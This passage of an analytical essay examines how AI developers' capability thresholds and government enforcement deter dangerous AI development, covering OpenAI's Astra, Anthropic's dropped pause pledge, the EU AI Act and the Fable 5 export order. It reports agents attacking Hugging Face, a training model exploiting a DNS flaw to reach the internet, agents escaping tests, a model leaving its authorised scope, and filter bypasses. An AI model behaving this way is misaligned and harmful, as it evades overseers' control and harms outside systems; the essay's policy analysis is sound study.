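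The objection is that these lines forbid a lot of harmless work. The factories that make AI chips also make processors for phones and laptops. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* cites a report that training AI models takes only about a quarter as much computing as using them, so a limit on chips would mostly affect people who use finished models. Abecassis concedes that his approach would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. Barnett's version permits the use of existing models, but if states didn't trust the monitoring, they might have to switch their chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm that they were off.

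Forbidding harmless work also makes deterrence harder. Suppose a state would gain 100 from the ordinary uses of a large data centre and another 20 from a dangerous project inside it. If only the project is forbidden and there is a 20 per cent chance of detection and response, a loss of more than 100 deters the state (20 / 0.2). If the whole data centre is forbidden and the chance rises to 90 per cent, the state has 120 to gain, so the loss has to exceed 133 (120 / 0.9). The enforcer therefore needs a larger threat even though it is much more likely to detect a violation. It must also be willing to carry out that threat against a data centre that may be doing only harmless work, such as translation, as the United States had to be willing to press South Korea over a plant with civilian uses.

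The balance would shift towards the line at the data centre if the dangerous project were worth much more than everything else there, as MIRI and the MAIM paper say it could be. If the project brought a gain of 500, the line at the project would need a loss of 2,500 to deter crossing, and the line at the data centre only 667. But states that doubt AI will bring such an advantage have little reason to accept a line at the data centre.

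Barnett offers a way to put off that choice. Governments could start tracking chips and keeping them in places they can monitor, which he expects to cost relatively little, and decide later whether to restrict training. Waiting is risky because chips spread and algorithms improve in the meantime, and he thinks governments may not be able to tell when restraint is no longer possible.

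## What developers did when they reached their own thresholds

Companies set most of the existing capability thresholds themselves, and since May 2025 several have reported that a model had reached or might have reached one. No regulator or rival had threatened to punish them for reaching a threshold, so these cases mostly show how companies treat their own promises.

### What the companies promised

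Karnofsky's tripwires, which tie an ability to the safeguards it requires, are a form of if-then commitment. Jackson and colleagues trace the current frameworks to a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 AI developers signed commitments to publish thresholds of intolerable risk and not to develop or release any model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. They appointed nobody to enforce the commitments. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what the resulting policies share, including conditions for halting development if a model gains a worrying ability before the safeguards are in place.

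OpenAI already had a framework when it made its pledges in Seoul. In its progress report on them, OpenAI (2025) called the framework "a living document", and two months later it published a new version. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement, and sets two levels for each, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

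Some of the definitions are fairly concrete. A model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021, a baseline that stays fixed as tools improve. One test for Critical self-improvement is whether AI can produce advances as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, and keep up this pace for several months.

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up (quoted in PC Gamer). Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and sets lower alert levels to warn that a model is getting close to one.

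| Company | What a crossing triggers | Who decides | Who inside could object |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025 version) | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them | The chief executive or a delegate, on the advice of a Safety Advisory Group | A committee of the board, which may reverse the decision; any employee |
| Anthropic (before February 2026) | Stricter security and release standards, and a pause if they weren't ready | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some directors; any employee |
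| Google DeepMind (September 2025 version) | A response plan, and a written safety case before general release | Internal governance councils | Members of those councils |

No outsider has a veto at any of the three developers. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of its Safety Advisory Group to one-year terms and can act without the group's advice.

OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a rival releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable protection. It would have to confirm that the rival had done so, announce the change, judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) pointed out that OpenAI might therefore release even a Critical model if a rival had done so first.

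### How outsiders graded the promises

Outsiders gave these policies low scores. Stelling and colleagues compared twelve companies and scored Anthropic highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8, with a median of 18. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

Several of the low marks concern how a company would respond if it crossed a threshold. No company reached 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Several also measured their risk against that of competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. But these grades are for written policies, and a company with a vague policy might still behave cautiously. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns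 for limits on advanced AI, also considered conduct in its AI Safety Index of July 2025. It gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, called OpenAI's High threshold for hacking vague and its Critical threshold "extremely high". OpenAI reported a model at the Critical level less than 17 months after publishing its definition of that level.

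### Crossings that led to more safeguards

The first companies to reach a threshold added safeguards before they had proof that their models had crossed it. On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards, which it had designed for models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical education to make a weapon of mass destruction. In one trial, participants planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high with the model as others did with only the internet. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 was over the threshold, though it hadn't established that it was. It added filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and more than 100 security measures against theft of the model's weights.

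In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. It did the same for GPT-5.3-Codex's hacking capability in February 2026. Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August 2025 with extra safeguards after the model reached an alert level for chemical and biological weapons.

All of these models went on sale, and none of the companies announced a halt in development. But the thresholds seem to have influenced how the companies prepared. In June 2025, a month before it released ChatGPT agent, OpenAI described the safeguards it was building for biological risks. One would expect this of a company that took its own rule seriously and didn't want the rule to delay a product.

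The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of omitting safeguards against a misaligned model for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework lists these safeguards among the requirements for models with High hacking ability, but the accompanying description of the risk mentions hacking "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI answered that the safeguards applied only to models that also had such autonomy, and conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

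Anthropic changed its security requirement shortly before it had to meet it. The changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists a revision dated 14 May 2025, eight days before the release of Opus 4, that narrowed the range of insiders whom Anthropic's ASL-3 security had to stop from stealing the weights. The change may have been realistic, since few companies can defend themselves against trusted engineers, but the timing makes it harder to tell whether Anthropic changed the requirement because it was wrong or because it was inconvenient.

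### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic replaced its policy in late February 2026, soon after judging that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of its threshold for automated research but that later models might reach it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause and turned some of its planned safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. One was RAND's Security Level 4, which is meant to withstand most standard operations by the world's most capable hackers. Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had, and promised a public safety roadmap and regular risk reports, some with outside review. It would still delay development if it believed it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

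Firstpost reported that Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic argued that some of its commitments made sense only if other companies matched them, because a careful company that fell behind would have less influence on safety. In the earlier notation, this is the p × B term, the expected loss from letting a competitor cross first. If a company with a three-month lead pauses for five months to meet its own standard and its rivals don't pause, it ends up two months behind.

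The argument has some force, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, so it could have foreseen the problem. A commitment that lapses when rivals fail to match it restrains a company mainly when the company has little to lose by holding back. Dropping the pause is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul pledge, which Anthropic had signed and which made no exception for competition.

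Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, including in response to less careful competitors, but some outsiders remember employees describing it as binding. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now give no weight to any laboratory's safety promises. If so, Anthropic has made later promises less credible, including those of other companies.

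Anthropic continued to revise its policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on 2 April, and the company had reached Version 3.4 by 8 July. Each version has a changelog, so outsiders can at least follow what changed.

### OpenAI reaches the Critical level

OpenAI's framework required the company to "halt further development" if a model reached the Critical level in hacking, until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. The 2025 version described in detail only the safeguards for the High level.

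On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, a conclusion it had come to the night before. It paused internal Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. Other work on the model continued.

OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) on 18 August. Many Astra training and evaluation jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI was moving safety research first. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was also on hold. The company described its revised framework as future work.

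On 28 August OpenAI restarted that large run, and on 1 September it declared Astra Critical. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took effect when the browser opened a web page. In the same announcement, OpenAI said its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. Two days later OpenAI began a limited release, with the advanced hacking abilities reserved for a small group of testers.

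The safeguards had improved but could still be bypassed. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden hacking requests that used tricks to get round its training, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would have a 59 per cent chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.915¹⁰). OpenAI therefore also relied on filters, account checks and monitoring. According to Axios, OpenAI warned that these measures might block legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

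Whether OpenAI kept its word depends on how one reads the instruction to halt. The halt was to last only until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, and the company described stricter controls on the day of its first warning. It also didn't formally place Astra at the Critical level until it considered the safeguards sufficient. One can therefore read the instruction as never having required a full halt.

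The stricter reading seems closer to what an outsider would have expected in 2025. OpenAI had almost 16 months to write a Critical standard before it needed one. When it suspected that Astra was Critical, it continued some of the model's development for three and a half weeks while it built the safeguards. Under the framework, OpenAI itself makes the formal finding that triggers the halt, so it could wait until its safeguards were ready and announce them together with the finding. There is no evidence that it delayed the finding on purpose, and it did restrict work on suspicion alone. But a regulator who adopted this rule would do better to require the halt as soon as a developer cannot rule out that a model is Critical.

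### Halts that followed incidents

OpenAI had another reason to slow down that August. In July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, though Astra was not involved. Immediately afterwards, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then restored these jobs one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release.

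On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training exploited a faulty DNS setting to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

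| What the company stopped | What prompted it | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research jobs in which frontier models ran code or used internet tools | Hugging Face attack | Varied by job |
| Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's models for release | Mainly the Hugging Face attack | Two weeks |
| Astra work that failed stricter security rules | Possible Critical level | Varied by job; much of it still paused on 18 August |
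| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Both | Until 28 August |
| Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models | Escape on 20 September | 11 days |
| Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Behaviour in internal tests | Planned October release shelved |
| Start of training for Anthropic's next frontier model | Higher safety standard | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's posts don't clearly separate the causes. In August it attributed the general slowdown to both the attack and the evidence about Astra, while in September it linked the two-week pause to the attack. The threshold's clearest effect was that OpenAI imposed its strictest security rules on Astra after concluding that the model might be Critical (third row).

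The incidents led to the broader halts. Managers could hardly dispute that the incidents had happened, whereas a company that only suspects an ability can more easily continue while it investigates.

### Restraint without a crossing

In late September OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. On 18 November OpenAI discussed the decision in *Managing frontier AI risk* and described its use of safety cases during training.

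The tests exposed a problem with the model's behaviour, not a new level of ability. The Critical threshold may still have contributed to OpenAI's decision to hold the model back, because the company's framework requires protection against a Critical model's own misconduct, and a successor to Astra would presumably be Critical too. Four weeks earlier, on 1 September, OpenAI had reported that Astra never tried to break into surrounding systems in tests modelled on the Hugging Face attack, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had tried in 56 per cent of them.

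Anthropic slowed down without having crossed a threshold or had an incident. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pre-training, the first long stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that he wanted better protection for the weights and better alignment, and that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees to safety work. Rojas (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the current models would stay available.

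Amodei called the six-week delay substantial in an industry where leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If time horizons double every four months and the delay carries through to later models, Anthropic's best model on a given date would have a horizon about 21 per cent shorter than without the delay. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, so the delay shows that a company can hold back without a rule requiring it. It also shows how much outsiders depend on the chief executive's judgement when there is no such rule.

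Qatar Day's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training to Strengthen Safety Measures* (2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to help develop more advanced ones. A waiting period is easier to check than a level of ability. But researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime, so the company loses only the extra help the new one would have given.

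On the day of Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed common thresholds in *People must remain in control of the future*, each of which a developer could pass only after showing adequate safeguards. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI complained of the "real competitive cost" of its September pause and of not knowing whether rivals followed similar standards. OpenAI used this argument to ask all developers for promises, although Anthropic had used much the same argument to drop one.

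OpenAI suggested perplexity, alongside other evaluations, as the basis for these thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, and one that always gave it one third would have a perplexity of 3. Developers can measure perplexity during training, and Du and colleagues' finding that some abilities appear once prediction errors fall below a certain level gives the idea some support. But perplexity depends on the choice of text, and scaffolds can make a model more capable without changing it. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reported that OpenAI proposed to focus the first threshold on whether developers can reliably monitor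 the model's behaviour.

### Three readings of the record

Thresholds changed the safeguards and release of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex, but not their development. Astra is a partial exception, because OpenAI paused some internal work on the model as well as limiting its release.

The case that thresholds slow development rests mostly on Astra, and the effect OpenAI has documented is modest. Its stricter rules stopped some jobs until staff could move them to secure systems. The hold on the largest training run had two causes, and the 11-day halt in September followed an incident. The slowdown lasted only weeks.

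Critics also suspect companies of moving their thresholds when they reach them. OpenAI kept its definition of Critical, judging Astra by the wording it had published in 2025. Companies have more often changed what they must do if they cross a threshold. Anthropic narrowed its security standard days before applying it. Later, when it expected to cross its research threshold soon, it dropped its promise to pause.

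OpenAI's 2025 rewrite is a weaker example. Fortune reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. But that limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, so the change was smaller than it sounds. OpenAI explained the rewrite by saying it was releasing models more often, needed tests that could keep pace, and would soon have models that required serious safeguards.

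Companies' responses seem to have depended largely on how much they had to give up. They applied thresholds early when the consequence was a filter or better security, but revised the commitment or read it narrowly when the consequence was a halt. Anthropic's delay in November is a partial exception, though the company chose how long it would last and could end it. We have only a handful of cases, mostly from two companies, so the next crossing could change this conclusion.

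### What a counterfactual would need

Measuring a threshold's effect requires knowing what the company would have done without it. For Astra, the best evidence would be OpenAI's training and release schedule from early August and a record of which rule stopped each job. If, for example, OpenAI paused 100 jobs, but the rules it introduced after the Hugging Face attack would have stopped 60 of them anyway, the threshold would account for only 40 of the pauses.

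Another approach is to compare companies with and without a threshold for the same ability. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, although its policy had no formal threshold for hacking. OpenAI might therefore have restricted Astra even if it had never defined a Critical level. This is only one comparison, and Anthropic may have been following a practice that thresholds had helped to establish.

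Researchers could also compare models just above a threshold with models just below it. If a company treats two nearly identical models very differently, the rule is probably the reason. This would be difficult at present, because the people who judge whether a model has crossed the threshold also know the consequences of each answer.

None of these methods would capture the purest case of deterrence, in which managers cancel or redesign a training run because they expect it to cross a threshold. As with Miller's sanctions, studying only the crossings would miss these successes. Embedded evaluators could look for them in the minutes of planning meetings and rejected proposals for training runs, if companies kept these records and let the evaluators read them.

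## Enforcement by law

A company that breaks its own promise mostly risks bad publicity, whereas a government can fine it or take its product off the market. All the developers in this section are companies. In December 2026, these were the main regimes that applied to them or soon would:

| Regime | What a covered developer must do | Who checks | Largest penalty | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
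| EU AI Act | Test its models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, whichever is higher; withdrawal of the model | Requests for information |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report incidents | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | No known fine |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same | A new state office and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
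| White House Accord | Set up internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | The company and its auditor | None | – |
| US export controls | Keep a named model from foreign nationals unless licensed | Commerce Department | Criminal and civil penalties | Two Anthropic models, June 2026 |

### Four months of European enforcement

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026 (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). It can now demand documents, test models itself and order a company to reduce a risk, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can also block a model from the European market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or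 3 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million.

The EU AI Act doesn't set a capability level at which a company must stop, but companies that sign the accompanying code of practice, as OpenAI and Anthropic have, commit to setting their own limit on acceptable risk and going no further with a model that exceeds it. The European Commission can fine a company for negligent as well as intentional breaches, which gives developers a reason to look for dangerous capabilities they didn't intend to create.

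The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, who represents AI providers, describes the office's approach until then as very cooperative in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a Commission spokesman warned that the EU could restrict or even recall models in extreme cases. According to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), it is new for the Commission to raise a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents.

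In November the Commission again questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped from tests, asking how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. The companies had been reporting incidents, but Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that Brussels lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The Commission received the companies' replies on 24 November and had not penalised either company by early December, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December or January.

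The case may depend on whether the Act covers models that a company is still testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. On that reading, a company might be able to build a very dangerous model and use it internally without breaking the rules, as long as it didn't escape. Bloomberg's sources suggested a stricter reading, in which the escapes could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

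The duty to report incidents also has a gap. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the Act's definition of a serious incident may not cover incidents without physical damage. The Commission's guidelines avoid this problem by counting serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents.

Even good reports need people to read them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate. The study recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose AI by 2030. Companies may also doubt that the Commission will use its strongest powers, since President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

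### American states and the White House Accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its strictest requirements on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of contributing to a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, summarize for the state the risks from models they use internally, and normally report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

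The attorney general can also seek a penalty if a company doesn't follow its own framework. SB 53 therefore gives a voluntary threshold some legal force. The Midas Project relied on this provision when it accused OpenAI over the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. But a company may rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company whose framework commits it to little also faces less risk of a penalty.

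New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's, though it gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident.

Senator Jerry McNerney introduced another Californian bill, SB 813, in 2025. As introduced, it would have let private bodies approved by the state certify developers, giving those developers a defence in some lawsuits over injury or damage. A developer that failed an inspection could then lose legal protection, even if nobody fined it. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. An auditor who can examine unreleased models would be more likely to notice that a developer had crossed a threshold than an official who reads the company's own reports.

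The federal government has relied on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article that calls the document a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", dismisses it as voluntary and non-binding. The Accord could still help if auditors publish what they find, but it sets no penalty for a company that ignores them.

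A federal law would probably need some Republican support. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November. If all of them backed a bill, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a veto by Trump, who opposes binding rules, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 House Republicans.

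### The government shuts off Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government acted against a model within three days of its release, without a law written for the purpose. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Claude Mythos 5 to a few partners working on cyber defence. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had filters to block dangerous hacking requests. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way round the filters. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called the administration.

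Officials spent hours the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Then the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either model, even those living in the United States and working for Anthropic. The department's letter arrived at 5.21 p.m. and did not explain the security concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening. Its other models stayed available.

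The government never published the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) gives the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence. The department often sends such letters to sellers of chip-making equipment, but had never sent one this broad. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known use of export controls of this kind. If the 2018 law was the basis, anyone who wilfully defied the order risked up to 20 years in prison.

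The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the method led Fable to find some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, also thought the response was out of proportion. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

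The Commerce Department let selected organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the company also agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models.

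The order concerned capability as well as the faulty safeguard. An official told Axios that other companies' models did not reach the bar set by Mythos, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. "Mythos level" is a capability threshold, but nobody outside the government could say which test results would put a model below it. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the government didn't seem to know what would satisfy it. Leicht's *Locked Down* reports that in August the administration declined to publish its framework for access to frontier models.

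The government had at least shown that it could and would act, and this probably affected the next release. Later in June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to partners approved by the administration. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House had requested this, so we can't tell how much OpenAI was responding to the request rather than to what had happened to Anthropic. One person told Axios that companies would "not screw with the White House" from then on.

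It is much less clear what a company should do to stay out of trouble. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, and *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers saw the order as further punishment. If companies believe the government chooses its targets for political reasons, a model's abilities matter less to their decisions. Others told Anthropic that it had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. That lesson would be bad for deterrence because it gives companies a reason to say less about what their models can do.

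### Laws that forbid an ability

None of the AI laws described above forbids a company from training a model with a given ability. They require the company to disclose, test, report or add safeguards. Even the order against Fable and Mythos restricted who could use the models, and Anthropic kept both.

The closest example is a narrow European ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may sell or use such systems in the EU, and companies that do so risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The ban covers what a system produces, and an offending image is much easier to recognise than the ability to automate research.

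Some campaigners want a law that forbids AI above a certain level of general ability. Andrea Miotti of the non-profit ControlAI proposed in Persuasion that the United States prohibit superintelligence at home and seek an international ban. He wants governments to monitor chip factories and data centres, so in practice they would enforce the ban through proxies for ability.

Most governments regulate how AI is used rather than what it can do. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in the draft survey *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined rules up to 30 July 2026 in the EU and 19 other jurisdictions. It covers only jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, which excludes the United States and China. Only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law. Prohibitions applied to what someone does with an AI system nearly four times as often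 as to what the system can do, so authorities usually have to wait for someone to misuse it. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models, and almost none of the evaluation bodies had the power to act on what they found.

A law on how AI is used deters developers only if it makes them liable too, or if customers avoid products that could get them into trouble. A user who faces prosecution for a cyberattack has no say in whether a company trains a model that can carry one out. Supporters of regulating use want developers to be free to experiment, while supporters of rules for models want to put the burden on a few developers and leave users alone (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

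The survey also discusses whether a country without its own frontier company can influence what foreign companies build. One argument that it can't is that a company can sell the same model everywhere and only add paperwork in Europe. The opposing argument is that the EU's code of practice calls for safety measures in the model itself, and a company would rather apply those worldwide than make a separate version.

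Reporting thresholds are also open to salami tactics, because small incidents can add up without any one of them triggering a report. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of SB 53 with the EU's Act that found no mechanism for combining related incidents that each fall below the threshold, and no duty to report near misses.

### What the largest fine means to Anthropic

Even the largest European fine is small next to Anthropic's sales. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing a single source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. If that unaudited figure were a full year's turnover, the EU's maximum fine would be $1.95 billion, or about 11 days of sales. The actual maximum would be lower, because the Act uses turnover from the previous financial year and Anthropic is growing fast. California's $1 million fine would equal about eight minutes of sales,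 though the state could fine Anthropic for several violations.

Suppose that Anthropic could raise its sales by a tenth for three months if it released a model before the required safeguards were ready. That would bring in about $1.6 billion. If all of this were profit and there were a 20 per cent chance of detection and punishment, as in the first example of deterrence by punishment, the expected fine would be only $390 million. The EU could deter Anthropic in either of two ways:

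- It could raise the chance of punishment from 20 to at least 84 per cent and keep the present fine.
- It could keep the chance at 20 per cent and raise the maximum fine to about $8.1 billion, or 12.5 per cent of turnover.

A technical lead may be worth much more than three months of extra sales. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in its latest funding round before June, and Common Dreams cites a report of a nearly $2 trillion valuation for its planned public offering. These valuations are estimates of future profits. If a lead added 1 per cent to the lower one, it would be worth about $9.7 billion, five times the largest fine. The fine would then be too small to deter a developer even if it were certain to be imposed.

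Losing access to a market could deter a developer more than a fine. If Europe accounted for a fifth of Anthropic's sales, a six-month ban on all its models would cost it $6.5 billion in revenue. A ban on one dangerous model would cost less, but it would take away much of what the company had hoped to gain from that model. The Commission would have to be willing to cut off European customers, who would complain much sooner about losing a model than about a fine.

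### Certainty and severity

Research on crime gives regulators another reason to focus first on making punishment more likely. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the evidence in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and concluded that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment, and that making long prison sentences even longer adds little deterrence. Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary's *Criminal Deterrence* (2017) similarly found good evidence that more police reduce crime and weaker evidence that harsher sentences do.

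Nagin's conclusion is mostly about the chance of arrest, which corresponds to detection. He had much less evidence on how much the chance of punishment after an arrest deters people. A regulator that can see what a company is doing but rarely takes it to court can't assume his finding applies.

Firms also differ from the people in these studies. Many offenders act on impulse and hardly think about a sentence ten years away, whereas a large company has lawyers who can estimate a future fine. The severity of a penalty might therefore matter more to companies. But shareholders pay the fine, and the manager who made the decision may have left by then.

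The evidence on firms is mixed. Sally Simpson and colleagues reviewed studies of corporate crime in *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2014) and found that most single measures, such as new laws or punishments, had no consistent effect, but that combinations did better. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward found stronger deterrence among American pulp and paper mills in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005). One additional fine for water pollution reduced violations across a state by about two-thirds in the following year. Most of the improvement came from mills that had not been fined but had seen that the regulator was serious about enforcement.

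The same could happen in AI, where a few companies watch each other closely and a first European fine would be widely reported. But paper mills regularly measure and report their discharges, so the regulator already knew about many violations, and the fine mainly changed how mills expected the regulator to respond. An AI regulator often doesn't know that a violation has occurred. It would first need something like the mills' reports, such as regular test results for models that a company uses only internally, and an outside auditor to check those results.

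## Threats and agreements between states

A state has no legal power over an AI project abroad, so it has to threaten or reach an agreement with the government there, even if the developer is a private company.

### The argument for MAIM

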